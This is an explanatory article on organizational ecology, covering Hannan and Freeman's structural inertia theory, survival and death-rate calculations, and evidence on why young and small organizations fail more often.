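# Organizational ecology: structural inertia and selection for persistent organizations

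## Selection and adaptation as explanations of organizational change

Organizational ecology is a field of sociology that explains which kinds of organizations exist, and how many of each, by studying the rates at which organizations appear and disappear. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded it in the 1970s by applying mathematical models from population biology to firms, unions, universities and other organizations. At the time, the usual explanation in both management and sociology was that organizations survive because their leaders notice and respond to changes in the world.

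Adaptation and selection offer different explanations for why old organizations seem built to last. Firms that have lasted a century tend to have settled procedures, loyal customers and staff who know their jobs. Someone may have built them that way so that they would last, or firms without these features may have died, leaving only those that had them. Carroll (1984), in *Organizational Ecology*, repeats a count that Hannan and Freeman used: of the thousands of firms in business in the United States during the Revolution, 13 survived in 1977 as independent firms and seven as recognizable divisions of other firms. A study of those twenty might find that they were all cautious, but this would not show that caution saved them, because thousands of equally cautious firms may have failed. Even if caution did save them, their owners may have been cautious for other reasons.

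### Organizations, forms and populations

An organization here is a group of people that has a stated purpose, has rules about who belongs and who decides, and does not depend on any one member to continue. Organizations that share a blueprint (their goals, authority, technology and clientele) have the same organizational form. Hannan and Freeman compared the blueprint to the genetic make-up of a species. Researchers cannot observe the blueprint directly, so they infer it from an organization's written rules, what its people do, or what members and outsiders regard as the proper way to organize.

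A population consists of all organizations of one form that depend on the same resources in a bounded place and period, such as the daily newspapers of one city between 1850 and 1900. The boundaries are partly the researcher's choice, and Hannan and Freeman acknowledged that populations are useful abstractions, not fixed objects in nature. The working test is whether a shock, such as a new tax or a fall in demand, would affect the members in roughly the same way.

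One event can be selection at one level and adaptation at another, so the choice of unit matters. When a hospital chain closes its weakest clinics, this is selection among the clinics and adaptation by the chain. Arguments about "selection versus adaptation" make no progress if the two sides have different units in mind. Organizational ecology normally treats the whole organization as the unit of selection and the population as what changes.

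Founding and death also need definitions. Many attempts to start an organization fail before it begins operating. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) reports that researchers usually exclude these attempts and date a founding from when an operating entity takes in inputs and provides outputs, or from its formal incorporation. Death is harder to define, and Carroll counts three ways for an organization to leave a population: it dissolves, another organization absorbs it in a merger, or it changes so radically that it no longer has the same form.

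The number of organizational deaths can depend heavily on whether mergers count. Hannan and Freeman compared the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American industrial firms, in 1955 and 1975. Of the 500 firms on the 1955 list, 268 were still there in 1975, 122 had disappeared through mergers, 109 had dropped off the list without dying, and one had been liquidated. That makes one death in twenty years if only liquidation counts, and 123 if mergers count too. A merger can be a failure, a success for the owners, or something in between, and a death count does not distinguish these cases.

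### Death rates and survival curves

The death rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that a surviving organization ceases to exist. If 1,000 newspapers open in the same year and each has a 10 percent chance of closing in any year it is still open, on average 100 close in the first year, leaving 900. In the second year, 10 percent of those 900 close, leaving 810. About 349 remain after ten years and about 122 after twenty.

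The survival curve plots the share still alive against age. With a constant yearly death rate *h*, the share alive after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ, so a rate of 0.1 gives 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. If the death rate varies with age, the share is the product of the yearly chances of survival, (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₜ). Conversely, the death rate at a given age is the drop in the curve over the following year divided by its height at the start of that year.

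The death rate divides deaths by the number of organizations still alive because raw counts mislead. In the example, closures fall each year, from 100 to 90 to 81, and the curve flattens, but only because fewer newspapers are left to close. The death rate stays constant, so a twenty-year-old newspaper in this population is as likely to close in the next year as a new one.

### The 1977 argument

Hannan and Freeman made their case in "The Population Ecology of Organizations" in 1977. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002) traces it to Hannan's doubt that organizations could be as changeable as theorists assumed when so many of them fail.

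Hannan and Freeman wanted to explain why there are so many kinds of organizations. They opposed the adaptation view, in which managers, or whichever coalition runs the organization, scan their surroundings for threats and opportunities, work out a strategy, and adjust the structure to fit. They accepted that leaders form strategies and that organizations learn, and they said that a complete theory would need both adaptation and selection. But they saw no reason to think that adaptation accounts for most of the variety among organizations, and they thought that researchers had studied decision-making at length while almost ignoring which organizations die.

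Their argument turns on how hard it is to change an organization. Some of the obstacles that they listed are internal:

- Money already spent on plant, equipment and specialized staff does not transfer easily to other tasks.
- Leaders get incomplete information about what goes on inside their own organization and about what its units face outside.
- Reorganization shifts resources between departments. The losers resist at once, whereas the benefits are spread across the whole organization and arrive late.
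- Agreements about procedure and authority harden into norms, which give opponents of change a principle to appeal to and keep some options off the table. Few research universities, Hannan and Freeman observed, would respond to falling enrollment by giving up teaching.

Outside the organization, laws and taxes make it costly to enter some markets and to leave others. Information about the environment costs most in turbulent times, when leaders need it most. An organization that has won public acceptance for doing one thing may lose that acceptance by doing another. Finally, a strategy that is sensible for one organization may stop being sensible once all its competitors adopt it. So even if every manager could find the best response to a change, the population as a whole would not necessarily adapt.

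A defender of adaptation could accept most of this and reply that managers still choose, but from fewer options. Hannan and Freeman considered that reply and thought it too narrow a basis for research. They argued that the stronger the pressures against change, the more researchers should expect selection to explain organizational change. Their case therefore depends on the strength of those pressures, which in 1977 they asserted more than they showed. They acknowledged this, called for careful study, and meanwhile put the burden of proof on defenders of adaptation. In 1984 they went further and derived inertia from selection itself. The dispute spread quickly. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, sorted the field into six debates, one of which was between internal adaptation and environmental selection.

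### What each view predicts

Suppose drinkers in some country switch from draught beer to bottles. Whether adaptation or selection dominates, the country ends up with breweries that bottle. If adaptation dominates, the existing breweries install bottling lines, and a directory printed twenty years later lists mostly the same names. If selection dominates, most of the old breweries go on as before and close at a higher rate than they used to, while new breweries that planned for bottling from the start replace them, so the directory lists mostly new names.

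Adaptation and selection can both leave an industry fitted to its market. Someone who compares the industry before and after the switch may therefore credit the managers, because those who failed to respond are gone. Hannan and Freeman illustrated the limits of adaptation by noting that failing churches do not become retail stores, and firms do not become churches. Nobody disputes that, but the interesting cases are organizations that could conceivably make the change, where the question is how many do so in time.

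Researchers with records on each organization can calculate how much of a change came from selection and how much from adaptation. Suppose that half of 1,000 firms have a feature that lowers their yearly death rate to 5 percent, while the other half lack it and die at a rate of 20 percent a year. After ten years, about 299 firms from the first group and 54 from the second survive. If no firm has changed, selection alone has raised the share with the feature from 50 to about 85 percent. If 20 of the 54 adopted the feature, but too late to affect their odds of survival, the share is about 90 percent, with selection contributing roughly 35 percentage points of the increase and adaptation 6. Newly founded firms also affect the share, since they may have the feature more or less often than existing firms.

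Foundings deserve as much attention as deaths, because a form with a high death rate can spread if people start new organizations of that form faster than the old ones close. Carroll criticized the 1977 statement for treating mortality as the main force behind selection. The make-up of a population depends on the balance of foundings and deaths, which has little to do with the prospects of any single organization. Growth is another complication, and one that mostly doesn't arise with animals. Bureaucracy can spread through an industry because many bureaucratic firms appear or because one of them becomes enormous, but a count of organizations would reflect only the first.

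### Complete life histories

To tell replacement from transformation, researchers need to follow every organization in a population from founding to death, including those that lasted only a few months. In 1977 such data barely existed. Hannan and Freeman complained that the form of official censuses made it impossible to calculate death rates. Since then, much of the field's work has gone into slowly reconstructing whole industries from directories, registers and trade publications. *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (Hannan and Freeman, 1987), for example, covers American labor unions from 1836 to 1985. *Research*, Hannan's overview of the program, also lists automobile manufacturers, banks, credit unions, life insurers, newspapers, restaurants and semiconductor manufacturers.

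A list of the organizations that exist today cannot replace such a record, because it leaves out those that died, so researchers cannot compare them with the survivors. Organizations still alive when a study ends pose a smaller problem. The researcher knows that they lasted at least a certain number of years, and survival analysis can use that partial information without treating the end of the study as their date of death.

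Besides Hannan and Freeman, the names Glenn Carroll, Arthur Stinchcombe and Howard Aldrich recur in this literature. Carroll studied newspapers and breweries and later wrote with Hannan. Stinchcombe argued in a 1965 essay that new organizations are especially fragile. Aldrich connected organizational ecology to a general scheme of variation, selection and retention.

### Natural selection without genes

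Talk of selection among organizations can sound like a loose comparison with biology. The logic of natural selection is more general than biology, however, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps its most commonly cited summary. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stated three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in their form, functioning or behavior.
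2. Differential reproduction: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin points out that inheritance can be cultural rather than genetic, and that the conditions do not require competition for a scarce resource. For example, two strains of bacteria in a surplus of nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

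Organizations clearly vary and survive at different rates, but heredity is harder to establish, and critics dispute whether organizations evolve in Darwin's sense at all. A firm has no obvious offspring and, as Carroll notes, could in theory live forever. A favorable trait can therefore persist in a population without passing from parent to child, as long as the organizations that have it keep it.

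In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) distinguish two kinds of selection. In "subset selection", the environment removes some members of a population and leaves the rest. When a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, for example, the herd's average speed rises. Bankruptcies change an industry in the same way. In "generative selection", the survivors also leave imperfect copies. Among firms, this could happen when employees leave to start a business similar to their old one, or when a newcomer imitates a successful rival's routines.

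Survival alone removes variation in each round, so unless something else supplies new variants, the process stops once the population is uniform or empty. It also cannot produce anything that was not there at the start. For example, the fastest reindeer in the surviving herd is no faster than the fastest in the original one. Copying with errors does not have this limit, because each round supplies new variants for the next. Survival alone could therefore explain why old organizations have a durable feature that some founders happened to start with, but not why they have an elaborate arrangement that no founder had. That arrangement must have arisen through copying and modification, or because the organization changed itself.

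Neither kind of selection guarantees improvement. An avalanche kills reindeer regardless of their speed, and a dictator could close the most efficient firms in a country. Hodgson and Knudsen therefore insist that a difference in survival rates is not by itself evidence of selection for a trait; the researcher has to identify what caused the difference. Selection is also compatible with intention. Many bankruptcies result from managers' deliberate choices, and others from customers' choices, even if nobody chose the resulting mix of firms.

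Both kinds of selection require stable traits. If slow reindeer could become fast whenever a wolverine came near, we could not infer from its attacks which animals had been slow, and the herd's average speed would not depend on which ones died. The same is true of firms that can change faster than the market can eliminate them.

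## How selection for reliability produces organizations that resist change

Selection can only work on traits that last, and in 1977 Hannan and Freeman largely assumed that organizations have such traits. In their 1984 article "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (*American Sociological Review*), they proposed that selection itself makes lasting traits common. Customers, investors and staff prefer organizations that perform dependably, and the arrangements that make an organization dependable also make it slow to change. Organizations that resist change therefore become more common, even if nobody values the resistance itself.

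The core of the article consists of three assumptions and a theorem:

- **Assumption 1.** In modern societies, selection favors organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions.
- **Assumption 2.** Reliability and accountability require a highly reproducible structure, meaning one that stays much the same from day to day.
- **Assumption 3.** A highly reproducible structure creates strong pressure against change.
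- **Theorem 1.** In modern societies, selection therefore favors organizations with high structural inertia.

Structural inertia is how slowly an organization changes its core relative to how fast its environment changes. "The Population Ecology of Organizations" (1977) assumed inertia in order to argue for selection, but "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (1984) explained inertia as a result of selection.

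### Reliability and accountability

A temporary group can do almost anything a formal organization does. Carpenters who work together for one summer may build as good a house as a construction firm would, and charge less. But they cannot easily promise to build the same house again next spring, or produce a record of where the money went. Hannan and Freeman thought formal organizations owe their advantage to these two abilities, which they called reliability and accountability.

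An organization is reliable if the quality and timing of its work vary little, whatever their average level. Hannan and Freeman argued that people who face an uncertain future will often pay extra to be sure of getting an acceptable product when they need it. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) gives the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle and kept spare aircraft to honor the guarantee. On June 12, 1961, the airline provided an extra plane for a single passenger. The flight lost money, but the publicity was worth more than the loss.

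Low variance does not always help a firm. Suppose the yearly performance of two firms follows a bell curve around the same average of 100, with a standard deviation of 2 for the steady firm and 20 for the erratic one. If customers reject anything below 95, the steady firm satisfies them in 99 percent of years and the erratic firm in 60 percent. If they reject anything below 110, the steady firm almost never satisfies them, while the erratic one does in 31 percent of years. Assumption 1 is therefore more plausible for airlines and banks, whose customers want an acceptable minimum every time, than for film studios, which can survive on an occasional hit.

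An organization is accountable if it can document how it used its resources and which rules and decisions led to a particular result. Hannan and Freeman require the organization to give a consistent account in which proper procedures existed and led to appropriate actions, but they do not require the account to be honest. Demand for such accounts is especially strong where the work involves serious risk. In medicine, as Kelly and Amburgey point out, a patient's complete recovery may matter less than the provider's ability to show that its doctors followed accepted procedures.

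Hannan and Freeman argued for Assumption 1 but did not measure how much reliability lowers the death rate. They also limited the assumption to modern societies, where people expect organizations to justify themselves by rules and procedures. A medieval lord's household could presumably survive through personal loyalty instead.

### How routines create resistance

An organization can perform as it did yesterday only if most of its structure is still in place. A nurse who comes on duty at midnight can take over a patient from a colleague she has never met because both use the same chart and know who may change a prescription. The arrangement keeps working when nurses leave and others replace them.

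Hannan and Freeman attributed this continuity partly to routines, which are patterns of activity that an organization can repeat without designing them again. They drew on the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who had described routines as an organization's memory, maintained by use. The other source is institutionalization, through which members come to take an arrangement for granted. The hospital's staff would have little time for patients if they had to settle every morning who gives orders and what the hospital is for.

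Both also make change harder. If one ward adopts a new chart, every ward that exchanges patients with it must learn the new chart or risk mistakes. People whose skills and status depend on the old arrangement will defend it. Because everyone takes the arrangement for granted, a proposal to replace it can seem like an attack on the hospital itself.

Several of the internal and external obstacles to change that Hannan and Freeman listed in 1977 now look like side effects of what makes an organization dependable. Specialized equipment is hard to redeploy, but it also makes the product come out the same each time. Opponents of change can appeal to precedent, which also helps leaders give a consistent account of their decisions. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes inertia as a by-product of the routines and structures that strengthen reliability and accountability. If so, managers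 who removed their organization's inertia might shorten its life.

One objection to Assumption 3 is that some organizations have routines for change. A car maker may replace its models on a fixed schedule, using a highly reproducible design method. Such a firm is reliable yet changes constantly. A defender of the theory can reply that a new model usually leaves the firm's goals, authority, basic technology and customers unchanged. That reply works only if routines for changing these deeper features are rare, which is an empirical question.

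### The core and the periphery

Hannan and Freeman did not claim that everything about an organization is hard to change. They distinguished peripheral features from core ones, which they picked out by their role in attracting resources. They named four core features, here in order from the hardest to change to the easiest:

1. **Stated goals.** An organization's claim to public acceptance and support rests on its goals. If a hospital founded to treat the poor begins to work for profit, its donors lose their reason to give.
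2. **Forms of authority.** These determine who may give orders and on what grounds. Moving a hospital from control by doctors to control by managers takes power from people who are well placed to resist.
3. **Core technology.** This includes the equipment and infrastructure in which the organization has invested and the skills of its members. Replacing it takes money and retraining, but the purpose of the organization can stay the same.
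4. **Marketing strategy.** In a broad sense, this covers the kinds of clients that the organization serves and the ways in which it attracts resources from outside.

Peripheral features include the number of departments, the number of levels in the hierarchy, joint ventures and shared board members. Hannan and Freeman expected these to change more easily because changing them provokes less moral and political opposition and does not call the organization's identity into question. They borrowed the idea of organizational layers from the economist Anthony Downs. An organization's specific actions are on the surface, its decision rules are below them, the arrangements for making those rules are deeper still, and its general purposes are at the bottom.

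Deciding which changes belong to the core takes judgment. In their study of American airlines, Kelly and Amburgey treated a merger between direct competitors as peripheral, because it enlarges an organization without altering its basic nature, and a merger that took an airline into an unrelated business as a core change. These choices are reasonable, but others are possible. Researchers therefore need to classify changes before they look at which organizations survived, since otherwise they could reclassify awkward cases.

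### Inertia relative to the environment

A firm that needs three years to replace its core technology has low inertia if technologies in its industry last twenty years, but the same firm has high inertia if they last two. Under Hannan and Freeman's definition, inert organizations can therefore change, even often, as long as they change much more slowly than their surroundings.

Whether an organization can adapt in time depends on how often and how predictably conditions change, how quickly its leaders learn about the changes, and how quickly its structure responds to their decisions. Trying to adapt can be worse than not changing. If conditions shift every two years and a reorganization takes three, the firm pays for each reorganization and always ends up with a structure suited to past conditions. Hannan and Freeman regarded continual change of this kind as the worst possible situation.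 If people can build a new organization faster than an old one can reorganize, the new one may also take the opportunity first.

A direct test of the theory would measure both how fast organizations reorganize and how fast their environment changes. Kelly and Amburgey thought that measuring the environment's speed would take too much work, so they studied the response to one large shock. They report that early studies of this kind gave conflicting results. Singh, Tucker and Meinhard followed 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto from 1970 to 1982 and found that core changes became more likely during two legislative periods that they used to represent environmental change. Baum followed 756 day care centers in the same city from 1971 to 1989 and found that core changes became less likely when the cost of capital for small businesses rose. Baum's result may have a simpler explanation than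 inertia, since more expensive capital leaves less money for change.

Kelly and Amburgey studied American airlines from 1962 to 1985, a period that includes the industry's deregulation in 1978. The airlines were no more likely to change their strategic orientation after deregulation than before it. Kelly and Amburgey had predicted from inertia theory that such a shock would make change more likely, so they counted the result against the theory. But airlines that do not respond to deregulation seem inert by any ordinary standard, so a defender of the theory could cite the same result as support. The disagreement is hard to settle with a single shock, because the data do not show how fast an airline would have had to change to keep up.

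### How the inert share grows

A numerical example shows how selection could produce the result in Theorem 1. Suppose 1,000 organizations are founded at the same time. Half have highly reproducible, and therefore inert, structures and a death rate of 0.05 a year. The other half have less reproducible structures and a death rate of 0.15. If deaths occur continuously, the share of each group still alive after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), where *h* is the death rate and e is about 2.718. For small death rates, this is close to the year-by-year formula (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

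| Years since founding | Inert organizations alive | Other organizations alive | Inert share of survivors | Average death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 303 | 112 | 73% | 0.077 |
| 20 | 184 | 25 | 88% | 0.062 |
| 30 | 112 | 6 | 95% | 0.055 |

After ten years, 60.7 percent of the inert organizations and 22.3 percent of the others survive, which raises the inert share from 50 to 73 percent. Each organization keeps its original death rate, but the average falls from 0.10 to about 0.077 because those with the higher rate tend to die sooner. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the organizations had learned from experience. Researchers who study how age affects death rates face the same problem.

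The example also shows, without circular reasoning, how selection can strengthen inertia. Selection requires lasting differences between organizations, and here they differ from the start in how reproducible they are. Selection changes how many of the more and less reproducible organizations there are, but it did not create the difference between them.

Hannan and Freeman acknowledged that selection may be weak. In the example, the ratio of inert organizations to others grows by a factor of e^(*dt*) over *t* years, where *d* is the difference between the two death rates. With a difference of 0.10, the ratio rises from 1 to about 2.7 in ten years. With a difference of 0.01, it rises only to about 1.1, and the inert share goes from 50 to 52.5 percent. A change that small would be easy to miss in real data, and other influences could outweigh it.

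Hannan and Freeman also recognized that new entrants limit selection by continually diluting its effect. Suppose a new organization replaces each one that dies, and half of the entrants are inert. With the original death rates, the inert share reaches 66 percent after ten years instead of 73, and it can never pass 75. If only one entrant in five is inert, the share falls from 50 percent toward 43, even though inert organizations outlive the others by the same margin. The second case may be more realistic, because new organizations have had little time to develop routines.

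The reasoning from the assumptions to the theorem also has a gap. Even if every reliable organization is inert, some inert organizations may be unreliable, since an office can repeat a bad procedure for decades. Suppose that 30 of 100 firms are reliable and inert, with a death rate of 0.05 per year. Another 30 are inert but unreliable, with a rate of 0.25, and the remaining 40 are flexible, with a rate of 0.10. Selection strongly favors the reliable firms, yet the inert share falls from 60 to about 57 percent in the first five years and takes about twelve years to recover. It rises in the long run only because the reliable firms outlast the rest. Evidence that selection favors reliability therefore does not by itself show that inert organizations, taken together, have a lower death rate than flexible ones at any given time.

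### Formal versions of the theory

Gaps of this kind are hard to see in a theory stated in ordinary English. *A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology* therefore translates Hannan and Freeman's argument into first-order logic, a symbolic language for statements such as "every organization with this property also has that one". The translation makes it easier to check whether the argument is consistent, and it also yielded new theorems about inertia.

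Hannan and Carroll later rebuilt the theory with László Pólos. Their 2002 paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, defines inertia as persistent resistance to changing an organization's architecture, roughly its formal structure and system of governance. Inertia in this sense depends only on the organization, whereas under the 1984 definition the same organization could count as inert in one environment and flexible in another.

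Their main theorem is that the median level of inertia in a cohort presumably rises over time. If the organizations are ranked by inertia and the less inert ones die faster, the one in the middle of the survivors will be more inert than the one in the middle of the original cohort. In the logic they use, "presumably" means that the conclusion holds by default, but more specific information about a case can overturn it.

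The journal version, *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll 2004), states the theorem for a closed population, which no new organizations enter. This assumption removes the problem of dilution from the proof, but the problem remains in real industries, where founding continues.

The newer theory also goes beyond the 1984 article by deriving when selection for inertia should be strongest. In the 2002 version, Hannan and colleagues conclude that it is stronger when leaders are less able to foresee the consequences of a change. A change in one unit often forces changes in others. Leaders who do not see these connections underestimate how long a reorganization will take and what it will cost, so they begin changes they would otherwise have avoided. An organization that resists change avoids some of these mistakes. If its leaders could foresee everything, they would reorganize only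 when it was worthwhile, and resistance would offer much less protection.

Two features of organizations limit foresight. One is the number and complexity of the connections between units, which the 2004 article calls intricacy. The other is opacity, the extent to which leaders cannot see those connections. Selection for inertia should therefore be stronger among large banks, for example, than among corner shops. On this account, inertia can be an advantage even when the environment favors change, if leaders are bad enough at judging which changes to make.

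Hannan and colleagues also derive that selection for inertia weakens as "cultural asperity" increases, meaning as an organization's culture rules out more of the structures it could otherwise adopt. This is surprising at first, because a strict culture should make reorganization more dangerous and resistance to it more valuable. A possible explanation is that such a culture already prevents many changes, so additional inertia makes less difference to survival.

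These theorems all depend on their premises, and a proof cannot show that real organizations satisfy them. Some conclusions of inertia theory also contradict those of Red Queen theory, another part of organizational ecology, as Peli (2009) notes in *Fit by Founding, Fit by Adaptation*. Red Queen theory, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place, holds that competition pushes existing organizations to keep improving, which puts pressure on their rivals. Inertia theory instead expects change to come mainly from new organizations. Peli reconciles the two by defining environmental change and adaptation more precisely. If inertia theory is right about a particular population, the new entrants that lower its average inertia are also its main means of keeping up with a changing environment.

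## Why young and small organizations die more often

New organizations may bring much of the change in a population, but many soon close. In the United States, about one in five new business establishments closes within a year, and about half close within five years. After that, the survivors close at a much lower rate. Arthur Stinchcombe named this early danger the liability of newness in a 1965 essay. Researchers still dispute its cause, because the death rate can fall with age even if no organization gets better at surviving.

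### What new organizations lack

Stinchcombe started from the work that people must do before an organization runs smoothly. As Singh and Lumsden summarize the argument, members have to learn new roles and get used to one another, which takes a good deal of time and effort. A new cook in an old restaurant takes over an existing job that colleagues can explain, but in a new restaurant the fish may run out before anyone knows whether the cook or the manager orders it.

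New organizations often have to rely on strangers. The founders hire staff they have never worked with, borrow from lenders who do not know them and order from suppliers who want cash in advance. An older firm has learned whom it can trust, sometimes by losing money. A new organization also has no stable ties to customers, most of whom already buy from a competitor they know. Singh and Lumsden count the failure to win over these customers among the key reasons new organizations die.

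Stinchcombe expected the risk of death to be greatest for organizations of a new form. The founders of an ordinary school can hire people who already know what a teacher does, but the founders of the first airlines had to work out many of the jobs themselves.

### From reproducibility to a falling death rate

Hannan and Freeman built the liability of newness into their 1984 theory by adding one assumption, from which they derived two theorems:

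- **Assumption 4.** The reproducibility of an organization's structure increases with age.
- **Theorem 2.** Structural inertia therefore increases with age.
- **Theorem 3.** Death rates therefore decrease with age.

People in a new organization improvise much of what they do. Over time they settle into routines, and suppliers, customers and officials get used to dealing with them. The organization becomes harder to change as its structure becomes more reproducible, which gives Theorem 2. It also becomes more reliable and accountable, which gives Theorem 3.

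Like Theorem 1, Theorem 3 has a gap. Increasing reproducibility lowers the death rate only if most of what people repeat is worth repeating.

The evidence on Theorem 2 is mixed. When Singh, Tucker and Meinhard first analyzed Toronto's voluntary organizations, every kind of change they studied became more frequent with age, contrary to the theorem. After they controlled for the time since each organization's last change, changes to core features, such as the sponsor, became rarer with age, while changes to peripheral features, such as the chief executive, became more frequent. Singh and Lumsden also report that older American airlines changed their core features less often, and that older health maintenance organizations took longer to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status. Among day care centers, however, Baum found that the rate of strategic change rose and fell twice as the centers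 aged. Semiconductor firms moved further from their original strategies as they got older, but because changes accumulate, this could happen even if each firm changed less often every year.

Theorem 3 gives only a direction. To describe how far and how fast the death rate falls, researchers can use a formula named after William Makeham, a nineteenth-century actuary:

r(t) = a + b·exp(−c·t)

Here *r(t)* is the death rate at age *t*. The term *a* is the rate that remains once newness no longer matters. The term *b* is the extra risk at founding, so a brand-new organization has a death rate of *a* + *b*. This extra risk halves every 0.69/*c* years, so a larger *c* makes it fade faster. Makeham was describing human deaths, which become more frequent with age, so his exponent had the opposite sign.

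American data fit this formula well. For ten years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed the private-sector establishments born in March 2013. An establishment is usually a single workplace, such as one branch of a bank, so a firm can outlive several of its establishments. The last column of the table shows the formula's values for *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.35.

| Age in years | Still open | Closed during the past year, as a share of those open at its start | Still open according to the formula |
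|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 13.4% | 67.9% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 10.9% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 9.9% | 53.2% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 8.5% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 7.7% | 44.9% |
| 7 | 42.8% | 8.4% | 41.8% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 6.8% | 39.2% |
| 9 | 37.6% | 5.8% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7.7% | 34.8% |

With these values, the death rate is 0.25 at founding, about 0.15 at age two and 0.056 at age ten. If the same curve continued, 21 percent of establishments would still be open after twenty years and 13 percent after thirty. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, reports almost the same shares, roughly one in five and around 13 percent, from government records of businesses founded since 1994.

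First-year survival rates can be stable over time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), 79.6 percent of businesses that opened in March 1994 survived their first year, the same share as in 2013. Five-year survival varies more with the state of the economy. Rim notes that businesses that opened just before or during a downturn, such as those of 2001 and 2006–7, usually did worse than those that opened in the recovery.

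The cohorts of 2018 and 2019 broke that pattern. They had the highest five-year survival on record despite the pandemic, perhaps because of government loans and cheap credit. The national rate for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 was 51.6 percent, according to Axios' *Pennsylvania ranks among top states for new business survival* (2025).

More recent survival figures from Florida are lower. WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026) reports that 34,036 of the 75,380 establishments that opened there in the year to March 2021 remained in March 2026. The previous cohort had a five-year survival rate of 49.4 percent. Closures still became less frequent with age in the 2021 cohort. In the first year, 23.4 percent of the establishments closed, compared with about 10 percent of the remaining ones in the fifth.

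### When the clock starts

In 1983, Freeman, Carroll and Hannan published an influential test of Stinchcombe's idea. They compared the life histories of national labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers, and found that death rates fell with age in all three populations. The pattern differed between organizations that dissolved and those that disappeared in a merger. Size also affected death rates, but the effect of age remained when they controlled for size.

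Other researchers found that the first months were fairly safe. Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler (1990) studied firms registered with the Chamber of Commerce in Munich. The death rate started low, peaked at 0.018 a month and then declined, a pattern known as the liability of adolescence. A founder with savings can pay the rent for a while without customers, and will probably want to give the business a fair trial before closing it. Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal (1991) called this early period a honeymoon. They argued that goodwill, trust and commitment can protect a new relationship as money does, and that a larger initial stock of such assets should make the honeymoon last longer.

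Both patterns may be right, because researchers can measure an organization's age from different events. Aldrich and Yang (2012), in *What Did Stinchcombe Really Mean?*, argued that nobody had properly tested Stinchcombe's claim, because most studies began with registered firms. Stinchcombe was also concerned with the earlier period, when founders are still seeking money, staff and customers. Founders who give up during that period never appear in a register. The Utah Department of Workforce Services points out in *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025) that American government data have a similar gap, since they include only businesses that survived to their first March. A shop that opens in May and closes in November is not counted.

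Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, measured the age of ventures from a much earlier point. They used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people trying to start a business, then interviewed these founders every year until 2011. The founders reported the month in which they had taken each step, such as buying materials or earning their first revenue, and Yang and Aldrich dated each of 1,030 ventures from its first step. Because the survey missed ventures that had already failed, the analysis counted each venture as at risk of failure only from its first interview.

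The monthly death rate fell steadily from 0.031 at the start to 0.015 in the fortieth month, with no sign of a honeymoon period. Yang and Aldrich elsewhere give the highest rate as 0.026, but both figures are well above the Munich peak of 0.018. At a monthly rate of 0.031, nearly a third of ventures would close in a year, compared with about a fifth at 0.018.

Some of the difference depends on what counts as a death. A person who drops the plan for a food truck after two months has not closed an organization by the usual definition. Only 49 percent of the ventures in the survey had registered with a government agency, so Yang and Aldrich measured something closer to the risk that an attempt to found an organization will fail. Stinchcombe arguably had that risk in mind, but the 1984 theory does not cover it.

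The survey also provides a partial test of Stinchcombe's causes. Ventures whose owners had signed an agreement about their shares failed at a rate 46 percent lower than others. The rate was 32 percent lower for ventures that had retained an accountant, 30 percent lower for those that had retained a lawyer, and 26 percent lower for those that had started a business plan. Yang and Aldrich treat these steps as signs that the founders were developing routines. But founders may also hire an accountant because the business is going well. The analysis controlled for revenue and positive cash flow, which makes this less likely, but founders often know things about their prospects that do not yet appear in the accounts.

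The results give less support to the idea that relying on strangers causes failure. Founders who had worked together before or who came from the same household had no clear advantage. However, only 8 percent of the ventures had owners who had worked together, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

These results also count somewhat against the honeymoon account. Investing $1,000 in the first year was associated with a 23 percent lower failure rate, and investing $10,000 with a 39 percent lower rate. But the effect of early money was no longer statistically significant once Yang and Aldrich controlled for later investment. If an initial stock of capital protects ventures, early money should have had an effect independent of later investment.

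### Why small size is dangerous

Small organizations die more often than large ones, a pattern known as the liability of smallness. Hannan and Freeman included size in their theory through two assumptions:

- **Assumption 5.** Structural inertia increases with size.
- **Assumption 7.** Death rates decrease with size.

Large organizations rely more on delegation and written rules, which make them more predictable and slower to change. Singh and Lumsden present the lower death rate of large organizations as a consequence of this inertia. But there are simpler reasons why small organizations die more often.

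A small firm has little cash in reserve. If a large customer pays three months late, a chain can cover the wages from its other shops, while a single shop may have to close even though its business is sound. Banks are less willing to lend to small firms, so the owner often cannot borrow enough to cover the gap. Howard Aldrich and Ellen Auster, as reported by Singh and Lumsden, add that small firms find it harder to comply with several levels of government regulation and cannot offer workers the same stability or prospects of promotion. They also point to American tax law, which gave owners of small firms a reason to sell to larger ones, though such sales raise the death rate only if mergers count as deaths.

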